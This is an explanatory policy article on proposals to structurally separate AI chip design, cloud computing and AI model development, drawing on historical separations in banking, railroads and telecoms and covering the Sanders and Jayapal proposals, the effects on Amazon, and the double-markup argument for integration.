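# Structural separation of AI chips, cloud computing and AI models

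## What structural separation is and where it has been used

Structural separation is a rule that bars a company in one line of business from owning or controlling another specified line. The United States has applied such rules to railroads, banks, telephone companies and television networks, usually where a company supplied something its competitors could not do without. Since 2023, scholars, campaign groups and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules for the companies that make AI chips, rent out computing power and build AI models. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

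Google's dealings with Anthropic illustrate the conflict of interest behind the proposals. Google sells Gemini, a family of models that competes with Anthropic's Claude, but it also rents Anthropic computing power and supplies it with chips that Google designed. Google may also buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft are in a similar position. Together, the three companies hold $269 billion of Anthropic compute contracts, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). Cloud companies are also a sales channel for Anthropic. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

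If Google delivered computing power to Anthropic late, or on worse terms than its own model builders get, competition lawyers would call it foreclosure. Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or customers, or worsening their terms, to favour one's own business at another layer. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of the rest paid for research, so worse supply would set back the next Claude as well as today's service. Google has an incentive to treat Anthropic this way because it sells Gemini, whether or not it ever acts on that incentive. But it would also lose as Anthropic's supplier and possible shareholder.

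### The AI stack and the forms of separation

The AI stack is the set of layers that go into an AI product. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia is the leading designer, and Google and Amazon design their own. The second layer is cloud computing, where customers rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. The third layer is AI models, and the most capable models come from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots and coding tools. A company is vertically integrated if it owns businesses in two or more layers, and Google has one in all four.

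A separation rule can take several forms. Full ownership separation forces a company to sell or spin off one of its businesses, so that the two have different owners. A ban on particular activities keeps the company whole but bars it from named kinds of business. Ring-fencing is milder. It lets one owner keep both businesses, but puts them in separate legal entities and limits their dealings with each other.

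People use the term "structural separation" in different ways. Lina Khan, in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), a law review article she wrote before becoming the top US competition official, counts ring-fencing as a partial kind of separation. Telecoms companies tend to reserve the term for a change of ownership. The Italian network operator FiberCop lists the weaker measures in order of strength, starting with equal terms for inside and outside customers, then separate staff, offices and information systems, then separate management incentives and an independent board, and finally a separate legal entity under the same owner. A review by the OECD (2006), an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that several governments were strengthening the barriers inside integrated companies because they were unhappy with the access that rivals were getting.

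An access rule, also called a neutrality or common carrier rule, requires a company to serve all customers on fair and equal terms. Unlike separation, it does not restrict what the company owns. As Khan puts it, an access rule forbids discrimination, while separation removes a reason to discriminate. Lawmakers have often wanted both, and most of the historical regimes she studies combined them.

### Banks

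US banking law contains two separations that people often confuse. The older one separates banking from commerce, meaning ordinary business such as mining or retail. Khan traces it to the Bank of England's 1694 charter. Congress added a version to national banking law in 1864, and the modern rule dates from the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. That Act barred companies that controlled two or more banks from acquiring non-banking businesses and gave them two years to sell any they already owned.

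The main worry was biased lending. In Khan's example, a bank that ran a copper business could refuse credit to other copper companies, or require borrowers to buy its copper. Regulators would struggle to tell a biased refusal from an ordinary one. Congress also wanted to protect insured deposits from losses in riskier trades.

The 1956 Act did not cover holding companies that owned only one bank. By 1970 the six largest banks had formed such companies, and Congress extended the rule to them that year. The rule has also kept commercial companies out of banking. Walmart tried to acquire a limited kind of bank in 2005 and gave up in 2007, after opposition from business groups, unions and members of Congress. The basic prohibition is still law, but the Federal Reserve relaxed it around 2000, and Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley began storing aluminium, supplying crude oil and running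 power plants. Many of the biggest banks sold much of this business after it drew press and Senate attention in 2013.

Glass–Steagall, the more famous separation, consists of four provisions of the Banking Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the wave of bank failures in the Depression. They barred deposit-taking banks from underwriting most corporate securities (buying a new issue of shares or bonds to resell to the public), barred securities firms from taking deposits, and barred the two from affiliating. Senator Carter Glass believed that banks' involvement in securities made the financial system unstable. Critics also charged that banks had unloaded bad securities on the public, but the evidence for this is poor. A 1994 paper by the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan compared securities from before 1933 and found that those underwritten by banks' affiliates defaulted less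 often than similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks.

Starting in 1987, the Federal Reserve gradually let banks back into underwriting through affiliates. In 1999 Congress repealed the ban on affiliation but kept the limits on what a bank itself may do. So a single group may now own a deposit-taking bank and a securities firm, but the bank still may not underwrite corporate shares.

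After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress banned particular activities through the Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. The rule bars banking groups from proprietary trading, which is short-term trading for the bank's own profit, and from most investment in hedge funds and private equity funds. The aim was to stop groups with insured deposits from speculating with public support behind them. The rule has wide exemptions for underwriting, hedging, trading in US government debt, and market-making, in which a bank stands ready to buy and sell so that its customers can trade.

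These exemptions made the rule difficult, because a market-maker's stock of bonds can look exactly like a speculator's and differ only in its purpose. Regulators did not finish the detailed rule until December 2013. Congress exempted most small banks in 2018 and regulators simplified the rule in 2019, but the ban remains in force.

Britain instead chose ring-fencing, which requires a large retail bank to keep its core deposits in a separate entity that stays out of investment banking. A commission under the economist Sir John Vickers recommended it in 2011, Parliament legislated in 2013, and the rule took full effect on 1 January 2019. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) explains that ring-fencing makes retail banks simpler and so easier to supervise, and that it lets depositors still reach their money if the investment bank gets into trouble. The threshold was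 £25 billion of retail deposits until February 2025, when the government raised it to £35 billion. Five groups have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

The Treasury's May 2026 review keeps the ring-fence but loosens it. Under a planned "New Growth Allowance", a ring-fenced bank could do business that the rules otherwise prohibit, up to 10% of its risk-weighted assets for credit risk (its loans and similar exposures, scaled by how risky they are). The Treasury thinks this could make up to £80 billion of financing available. Banks would also get more freedom to share operational resources between the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group. According to the law firm Freshfields, the government refused to let them share financial resources because that could undermine the whole regime.

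None of this was final in the summer of 2026. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026) invited responses until 8 September, and A&O Shearman's *HMT consults on ring-fencing reform* (2026) notes that part of the package depends on a Financial Services and Markets Bill that was still in progress in July. Pressure on the boundary will probably continue, because banks can make money by moving more business inside the fence. The Treasury cites research that retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale funding between 2010 and 2019.

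### Railroads and telephones

By 1900 six railroad companies owned 90% of America's anthracite, a hard coal. Independent mines depended on the same railroads to reach buyers, but the railroads would not give them enough cars. In 1906 Congress responded with the Hepburn Act's "commodities clause", which forbade railroads to carry between states any goods they had produced or had an interest in. Before the clause passed, lobbyists won an exemption for timber and the removal of oil and gas pipelines, which an earlier draft had covered.

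The Supreme Court narrowed it further in 1909, holding that a railroad could carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal before moving it, and could own shares in a coal company that was genuinely distinct. Khan describes how one railroad then spun off a coal company that shared its directors and office building and had the railroad's vice president as its president. In a series of cases up to 1920, the Court looked past such arrangements to who was really in control, and by the 1920s common control in any form broke the law. Railroads still dominated coal, which some observers attributed to J.P. Morgan and other large banks having interests in both industries.

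AT&T raised the same problem in telephones. Its Bell System owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Laboratories. The Justice Department sued in 1949 over Western Electric's hold on the equipment market. The 1956 settlement left the group intact but confined it to telecommunications and made it license its existing patents free of charge. Using later patent citations, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that other inventors built more on Bell's patents outside telecommunications. The free patents had little effect within telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the network.

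In the 1960s, US data-processing firms relied on telephone lines, and the telephone companies wanted to enter data processing themselves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates those telephone companies, required "maximum separation" in 1971, in the first of its three Computer Inquiries. A telephone company could offer data processing only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment, and it could not favour or advertise that subsidiary. The FCC exempted the smallest carriers, and considered that the 1956 decree already kept AT&T out of data processing.

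The distinction between communications and data processing did not last, because new services did both. In 1980 the FCC instead distinguished "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services such as email and voicemail, and kept the separate-subsidiary requirement only for AT&T and GTE. In 1986 it dropped the requirement and allowed telephone companies to run computing services in-house, provided that they let rivals connect to their networks on equal terms and kept accounts that prevented cross-subsidy. The FCC's reason was that separation had deprived the public of efficiency and innovation. A federal appeals court twice found that the FCC had not adequately explained why the weaker rules would prevent discrimination, but the FCC continued to allow in-house services under an interim order until Congress rewrote telecommunications law in 1996.

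The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, alleging that it refused to connect rival long-distance carriers and rivals' equipment to its local networks. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case by 1981, argued that regulation could not fix this because limits on AT&T's earnings from local calls gave it a motive to seek profits in neighbouring markets by shutting out competitors. He wanted to put the regulated monopoly and AT&T's other businesses under separate owners. Khan points out that this theory applies only to regulated industries. That limits its use for AI, since no US regulator sets the price of cloud computing.

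AT&T settled the government's antitrust suit in 1982 by agreeing to a consent decree. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells". The decree barred the Baby Bells from making equipment and required them to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their local networks. So even the best-known American break-up involved both an access rule and continuing court supervision. Judge Harold Greene spent twelve years ruling on requests to relax the decree, until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced it.

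### Innovation after the Bell break-up

Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, which had developed the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, tested this with patent records. They compared the 232 technology groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 groups in which Bell had not been active, drawn from the same 75 broader fields. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison groups from the change in Bell's groups, on the assumption that the two would have moved together without the break-up. This assumption is reasonable because they moved together from 1970 until 1982.

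After the announcement of the break-up, patenting by US inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19.0% relative to the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.0% to 31.1%. This amounted to 14.2 extra patents a year per field, or about 1,065 a year across the 75 fields, equal to 2.6% of all US patents. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the rise, with 63% of it coming from firms that had patented before and 37% from newcomers. Patenting probably rose because the Baby Bells were free to buy equipment from any supplier. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

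Bell's own output is harder to judge because no other company was directly comparable. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared it with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's patenting before 1982. Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this benchmark, a drop of 24%. But they filed about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field and year by later citations. The fears for Bell Laboratories were therefore only half right, since its important work continued.

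This is good evidence that the 1982 settlement as a whole helped innovation. It is weaker evidence for ownership separation alone, because the settlement also included the equal-access duty and the ban on making equipment. Patents are an imperfect measure, as Watzinger and Schnitzer acknowledge, though they find that research spending in the industry also rose. They ran a similar test on the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had controlled the transport of oil and used that control against rival refiners, and found that patenting in oil technologies rose by 14.9%. The second case strengthens the evidence, but both companies were near-monopolies with a long record of excluding competitors.

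### Khan's argument for separation

Khan's subject in 2019 was Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple, each of which runs a platform and competes with the businesses that use it. She went back to the earlier regimes to find out what lawmakers had wanted from them, and identified six purposes:

- removing conflicts of interest, as with the coal railroads;
- stopping a company from using the profits of a protected business to finance its entry into another market;
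- keeping essential systems stable, which mattered most for banks;
- promoting diversity, above all in the media;
- preventing excessive concentration of economic and political power;
- making the rules easy to administer.

Her evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. On diversity, she relies on the FCC's 1970 rules, which barred the three big television networks from syndicating their own programmes or taking a financial interest in independent ones. The number of independent stations rose from 65 to 340 over the next twenty years, and Khan concludes that the rules worked. But cable and satellite television spread in the same period, and the FCC cited new technology when it ended the rules in 1995. On stability, she discusses the risk of so many businesses relying on Amazon's cloud, but concedes that vertical separation would mostly not reduce it, because it comes from concentration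 within one layer.

Khan's main argument against simply forbidding the bad conduct is that a company would have to act against its own interest every day, and officials would have to notice when it didn't. Favouritism can be so subtle that even the victim is unaware of it. Requiring equal terms also doesn't address what she calls appropriation, where a platform studies its customers' business data and uses it to compete with them. The usual remedy for that is an internal firewall, but she doubts that outsiders can check one. When Google bought ITA, a company whose flight-search software other travel sites used, the Justice Department required a firewall around those sites' information. It is not publicly known whether the firewall worked, and Google closed the service a year after the order expired.

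Khan would limit separation to dominant platforms that businesses cannot avoid and whose position looks durable, and only in markets where the platform competes with its own users. She wants a review every two or three years. She accepts that separation has drawbacks, including possible price rises and less investment by the platforms, but expects more innovation by independent companies to make up for them. She doubts that anything short of separate ownership would be enough.

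Khan's own history gives the least support to the claim that separation is easy to administer. It took years of litigation to establish what counted as a separate coal company, and the FCC had to redraw its line between telephones and computing within a decade. Khan acknowledges that the boundary is hard to define for new technology. It is probably fairer to say that separation replaces ongoing monitoring of conduct with a difficult argument about definitions, most of which happens early on.

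Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, from June 2021 to January 2025. In a *New York Times* essay of May 2023, she warned that AI could entrench the large technology companies because a handful of them controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that start-ups need. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff reported on them a year later. The inquiry was a study and did not break up any company. In February 2025, after leaving office, Khan wrote in the same newspaper about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a cheap and capable model. She argued that the United States would stay ahead by protecting competition at home, not by shielding its largest technology companies.

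### Wu's Separations Principle

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who later advised President Biden on competition policy, had proposed something broader in his 2010 book *The Master Switch*. His Separations Principle is that there should be "a salutary distance between each of the major functions or layers" of the information economy (quoted in the magazine *Reason*). Wu argued that those who create information, those who own the networks that carry it, and those who control the tools or venues people use to access it should be separate. Government should also keep its distance and not favour any of them. He called this a constitutional approach rather than a regulatory one because its purpose is to divide power, much as a constitution does between branches of government.

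Unlike Baxter, Wu was concerned with free speech as well as prices, and he did not confine the principle to regulated monopolies. According to an essay at Longreads, the principle is aimed at Apple, Facebook and Twitter as much as at cable and telephone companies. Skorup and Thierer, who criticize it in *Uncreative Destruction*, take it to mean banning vertical mergers and forcing companies that are already integrated to break up.

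*The Master Switch* spends only about five pages on the idea, according to one review. The reviewer could not decide whether Google created information or distributed it, and Google also already had Android phones and a good deal of optical fibre. A frontier lab is no easier to classify. It creates information because its model produces text, but it also controls access to information because many people now use its chatbot to find things out. Applied literally, Wu's principle might require separating the model from the chatbot, even before separating the lab from the cloud company whose computers it uses.

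## Proposals to split chips, cloud and AI models

Wu's principle gives little guidance on where to split the AI stack. Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, were more specific in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it. Since then, a policy researcher, two campaign groups and two members of Congress have also called for separations. The proposals share much of their reasoning but would break up different companies at different points in the stack.

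### Concentration in each layer

Narechania and Sitaraman start with chips, where estimates from 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at 80% to 95%. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes these chips, had 58.5% of contract chip manufacturing in 2022. Samsung, the only other company making similarly small and powerful chips, had 15.8%. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the machines that print the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each.

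AWS had more than 30% of the cloud computing market and Azure nearly 20%. Narechania and Sitaraman expect this concentration to last, partly because data centres cost so much to build. Customers also find it hard to leave a cloud company. They may have to change their software, hire developers who know another system, and pay "egress fees" to take out their own data. Some businesses said even a 20% discount would not make them move. Developers also write software for the clouds with the most users, which attracts more users.

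Ramzanali (2025) reports in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that the three hyperscalers together have two-thirds of the cloud computing market and operate about six in ten AI data centres worldwide. By comparison, the top three companies have 35% of US commercial banking, 63% of passenger air travel and 68% of fixed broadband. Concentration in cloud computing is therefore high but not extraordinary, about the same as in air travel, so the argument for separation has to rest mainly on what else the cloud companies own.

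At the model layer, Narechania and Sitaraman thought that the cost of data and training would often leave only one or a few general models for each kind of task. They also expected early leaders to pull further ahead, because users' queries provide data that improves the model, which attracts more users. This prediction has held up less well than the rest, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all still selling leading models in late 2026. But the case for separation doesn't depend on a monopoly in models. A cloud supplier can still have great power over a lab with strong competitors, or over a developer using a free, openly published model, because both need computers to run their models.

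### The harms they expect

Most of the harms Narechania and Sitaraman describe are predictions based on how other technology platforms have behaved. A company that sells access to its model could charge outside developers more than its own product teams, or give its own teams the better version first. A cloud company could copy a customer's product and build it into its own service. Several software companies have accused AWS of doing this, and fear of such copying may discourage investors from funding start-ups.

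Supporters of separation have less direct evidence from AI itself. Microsoft threatened to cut off search companies that licensed its search data if they used it to train their own AI models. In 2023, Nvidia reportedly preferred not to give large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it. In both cases a supplier was reluctant to help a customer that was also a competitor, but neither case involved a cloud company withholding computing power from a rival lab.

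Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about national security, inequality and democracy. A failure at one cloud company could stop dozens of AI applications, and a few very rich companies could gain political influence through their money and their control over information. Separating the layers would do little about such failures, as Khan conceded about Amazon's cloud in 2019.

### Rules in advance or antitrust suits

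Antitrust law already covers many of these harms. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep using it, but they think lawsuits come too late. A case can take years and deals with one company's conduct at a time, and courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past forty years. Meanwhile, the companies gain economic and political power, which makes strong regulation less likely. AT&T was broken up ten years after the Justice Department sued, which supports their point about delay, but the case also shows that a lawsuit can lead to separation without a new law.

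Many people object that AI changes too quickly to regulate. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the products change quickly but the supply chain doesn't. This was a fair description of chips and cloud computing, where Nvidia and the same three cloud companies still led in 2026. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that rules set in advance are only worthwhile if the benefits exceed the costs, and that a poorly targeted rule could keep new companies out.

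Supporters of separation also expect it to help innovation. An independent cloud company would have to improve its cloud to grow, and developers could build a wider range of products because no cloud owner would be pushing them towards its own. The best evidence for this is the rise in patenting by outside companies after the Bell break-up, although that settlement also required equal access.

### Where Narechania and Sitaraman would cut

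Besides separation, they discuss subsidies for chip manufacturing, equal-access rules, price regulation, rules that make switching clouds easier, publicly owned computing, and user-owned cooperatives. They consider separation most useful between the cloud and the layers above it. A cloud company would then sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, with no products of its own to favour.

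Narechania and Sitaraman are less sure about separating chips from the cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design alternatives to Nvidia's chips for their own data centres, so forcing them to give up chip design could protect Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman think competition is healthiest when there are several chip makers that own nothing further up the stack, but they acknowledge that designing chips and data centres together may have real technical benefits. If regulators agreed that it does, the two would let chips and cloud stay together and separate both from models and applications.

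Like Khan, they argue that separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment. They add that officials enforcing equal treatment may have to rely on complaints from customers, who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. They recommend equal-access rules alongside separation for dominant companies, because even an independent cloud company could turn customers away or charge some far more than others.

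### The cloud blueprint and the campaign groups

Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. His blueprint recommends six federal policies for cloud computing, beginning with structural separation. The others are neutrality, easier switching between clouds, designation of the cloud as critical infrastructure, limits on foreign ownership, and identity checks on customers. Ramzanali thought that few of the many people proposing solutions had worked out what lawmakers should do, so he included sample legislative text.

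Ramzanali's main concern about integration is that the hyperscalers' parent companies can supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same business. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic, competes with it and owns some of its shares. He also points out that large customers negotiate private discounts in return for committing to spend a certain amount, and that some receive cloud credits. These private deals strengthen the case for separation over equal treatment, because they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a rival lab is paying a fair price.

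In May 2025, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called for the large technology companies to divest their cloud businesses. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has listed several possible separations, including a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. That ban would apply to Nvidia, which a split between clouds and models might not affect. It might also apply to Google and Amazon, because they design chips too.

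### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. Its main purpose is public ownership. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half the company. A public fund would then keep the shares.

Section 4 would make each of these companies separate its AI business from all its other business. Existing companies would have 90 days after the bill became law to do this, and new ones would have 90 days after they met the definition. The FTC would enforce the requirement. The tax would fall only on the company that ended up with the AI business, so the separation would also determine what the public owned. For instance, the Treasury would get half of Amazon's AI operations but no share of its shops.

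After separating, an AI company could not:

- run any business other than AI;
- own shares in, lend to or otherwise finance a non-AI business;
- have an owner that is engaged in non-AI business;
- share an officer or director with a company that is not a covered AI company;
- take part in a joint venture with such a company.

The definition of AI business is broad. It includes any business with activities "related to" AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, or advanced robotics. It also includes any business that develops, distributes or sells models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that the largest models had reached by 2023. A data centre counts even if nobody uses it for AI, as long as it has a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or racks that can draw 20 kilowatts each.

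The Sanders bill would let one company own chips, data centres and large models, because it counts all three as AI business. Google would have to part with Search and YouTube, but Gemini, Google Cloud and Google's chips could stay together. The new company would still both supply Anthropic and compete with it. The bill's limits on shared directors and joint ventures wouldn't address this conflict, because they apply only to dealings with companies outside the definition of AI business. The bill is therefore closer to the old separation of banking from commerce than to the rule that stopped railroads from carrying their own coal. A public commission might still check favouritism, since it would vote the Treasury's shares and appoint directors, and one of its goals would be fair competition among AI companies.

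The American Action Forum, in *An End to AI Competition?*, warns that the $200 million threshold would probably cover more than the industry's leading firms. This seems right, because a manufacturer that sold enough self-driving tractors could count as an AI company under the robotics clause and would then have to stop making ordinary tractors.

Ninety days is also very little time. In 1956, Congress gave bank holding companies two years to sell their other businesses, and AT&T had about two years to prepare for its break-up. Some of the drafting also needs work. The ban on owners with non-AI business sets no minimum stake, so a strict reading might force out ordinary investment funds. One paragraph delays the tax until the separation is complete, while the next imposes it at the deadline even if the separation is late.

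### Jayapal's charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. The act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Jayapal had not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

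Under the framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Sanders's bill has no such split between layers. Jayapal wants the split to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Chartered companies would also have to stay out of search and social media, and could not own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Google would have to choose between Search and Gemini, and Meta between Facebook and its models.

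The framework would also ban interlocking executive boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals. The ban on cross-shareholdings could matter as much as the ownership rule, because hyperscalers hold minority stakes in independent labs. Companies that used a dominant position to suppress competitors or lock in users could face further separation orders.

In her press release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), Jayapal treats privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and market power as connected problems, and argues that tackling them in separate bills has let lobbyists divide the people affected. She also thinks that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and that fines don't deter companies from repeating them. In an opinion piece for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal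 Charter to Operate* (2026), she wrote that separation would keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses" and from being trained on data collected by tracking people. Separate ownership alone would not achieve the second aim, since an independent AI company could buy the data, so that part of her argument relies on the framework's ban on commercial surveillance.

In 2021 Jayapal introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it did not become law. The bill was close to Khan's position because it applied only to dominant platforms, whereas the charter would apply to AI companies of any size.

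The framework's biggest gap is that it doesn't define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast points out, or explain how the limits would apply to particular corporate structures. If the owner of a data centre counts as an AI company, every hyperscaler would need a charter and would have to leave search and retail. If only model developers count, a hyperscaler could avoid those limits by giving up its models. On a strict reading, a lab that wants to build its own data centres couldn't own them, and would have to keep renting from the companies it was trying to depend on less.

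### What Amazon would have to sell

Amazon has businesses in all the areas these proposals would separate. It has its own chips, AWS, and a family of models called Nova. AWS sells access to Nova and to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic and runs a huge retail business. The table applies five of the proposals to Amazon.

| Proposal | What Amazon would have to sell or spin off | What is unclear |
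|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Either AWS, or Nova and probably the Anthropic shares | Whether an online shop with AI features counts as an AI application |
| Open Markets Institute | AWS | Whether the chip business would go with AWS |
| AI Now Institute's ban on investments by chip designers | The Anthropic shares | Whether designing chips for its own cloud makes Amazon a chip designer |
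| Sanders bill | Either retail and all other non-AI business, or the whole AI business | Whether ordinary cloud services count as AI |
| Jayapal framework | The Anthropic shares, and either Nova or AWS with its chips | Whether Amazon could keep its retail business |

Under the Sanders bill, the Anthropic shares could probably stay with AWS and Nova. The bill forbids an AI company to own shares in any business "other than the applicable AI trade or business", and Anthropic's business is AI. The singular "business" leaves some doubt, but under US law the singular in a statute normally includes the plural. Amazon's robotics unit, however, would have to leave the retail company that uses its warehouse robots, because developing such robots counts as AI business.

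AWS is also hard to classify, because many customers use it for websites and storage unrelated to AI. Its newer data centres might still meet the bill's power and cooling tests, but some older ones might not. If ordinary cloud services did not count as AI business, Amazon would have to split AWS in two.

Jayapal told an interviewer at a conference on 1 December that her framework would require AWS to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and divest one, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Amazon would probably find the choice easy. If it kept Nova, it would clearly be an AI company and would have to give up retail as well as AWS. If it kept AWS, it might only have to sell Nova and its Anthropic shares.

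Even then, someone would have to decide whether to allow Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to other companies' models. Such a service could count as infrastructure or as dealing in AI systems. If it were allowed, AWS would still control an important sales channel for the labs and could favour some of them over others. Forbidding it would take that channel away from the labs.

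## The case for keeping the layers together, with or without access rules

Opponents of separation make two different arguments. Some think common ownership of chips, clouds and models makes AI better and cheaper, and that ordinary antitrust suits can deal with abuses. Others agree with Khan that a company has a conflict of interest when it supplies its own competitors, but they would control that conflict with access rules rather than break up the company.

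### Why integration might be efficient

Google trains Gemini on TPUs, chips it designs itself. The people who build Gemini know which calculations it repeats most often, so they can tell the chip designers what to speed up long before a chip goes into production. Separate companies can do some of this by contract, as Anthropic and Amazon have done in developing Amazon's Trainium chips. But Anthropic then has to share technical plans with a company that sells competing models, and it might share more with an independent chip designer.

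Integration also helps pay for data centres. Much of their cost is sunk, meaning the owner cannot recover it by selling up, according to the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google can use profits from Search to build data centres for its own future models before any outside customer has signed a contract. An independent cloud company would have to persuade lenders that customers will come. Khan counts this use of profits from a protected business as a reason for separation, and the CMA warned that heavy investment by the largest companies may deter new ones. After separation, long contracts with independent labs could replace some of the internal funding.

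In a 2021 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argued that breaking up companies with large economies of scale is usually unwise because it raises their costs. He thought making their services work with competitors' products was often a better remedy. The economist Richard Gilbert has also criticized proposals to separate platforms from the businesses that compete on them. The CMA found economies of scale in cloud computing, but they are a weaker objection to a split between layers than to a split within one, since AWS would have just as many data centres if Amazon sold its Nova AI models.

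The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that is generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, is more worried about losing competitors. In comments to the US Justice Department, written while Khan chaired the FTC, it pointed out that Google and Meta had fallen behind OpenAI despite having far more data. In April 2023, ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, while Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had 19.5 million. ICLE concluded that regulators had exaggerated the advantages of incumbents, and that holding back the large technology companies would protect the leading AI companies from some of their strongest challengers.

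Google has since caught up, which supports ICLE's view that Google is a valuable competitor but not ICLE's doubts about incumbents' advantages. Independent labs have also done well. Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). But ICLE's comparison mainly concerns data, and a lab can succeed with less data than Google while still depending on Google for computing power. Separation also wouldn't necessarily remove a competitor, since Gemini could continue under a new owner, although with less money behind it.

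### The double markup

The standard economic argument for vertical integration is that it avoids charging customers two monopoly markups. Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P units of an AI service at price P, the computing for each unit costs 20, and the model adds no other cost.

A single company with a monopoly on both computing and the model earns a profit of (P − 20)(100 − P) at price P. Profit is highest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100, where the company sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

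Splitting the company creates a cloud monopolist and a lab with a monopoly on models. If the cloud charges the lab *w* per unit, the lab treats *w* as its cost and sets its price halfway between *w* and 100. It then sells (100 − *w*)/2 units, so the cloud earns (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* is 60. The lab adds its markup and charges 80, and sales fall to 20. The cloud earns 800 and the lab 400. Customers pay more than they did before the split, and the two companies together earn less than the single company did.

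| Arrangement | Lab's cost per unit of computing | Price to customers | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopolist | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Separate cloud and model monopolists | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Competing clouds, one model monopolist | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Separate monopolists with a fixed fee | 20, plus the fee | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The problem disappears if competition between clouds pushes the price of computing down to its cost. The lab then charges 60, as the integrated company did. Strong competition between labs would remove the labs' markup.

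Contracts can also solve the problem of two markups. The cloud could charge only 20 per unit and take a fixed fee of, say, 1,000. The lab would again charge 60, because a fixed fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. The cloud would earn 1,000 and the lab 600, both more than with two markups. Committed-spend agreements, which the CMA found to be widespread in cloud computing, can work in a similar way. A lab that has promised to spend a certain amount pays nothing extra for computing until it reaches that amount.

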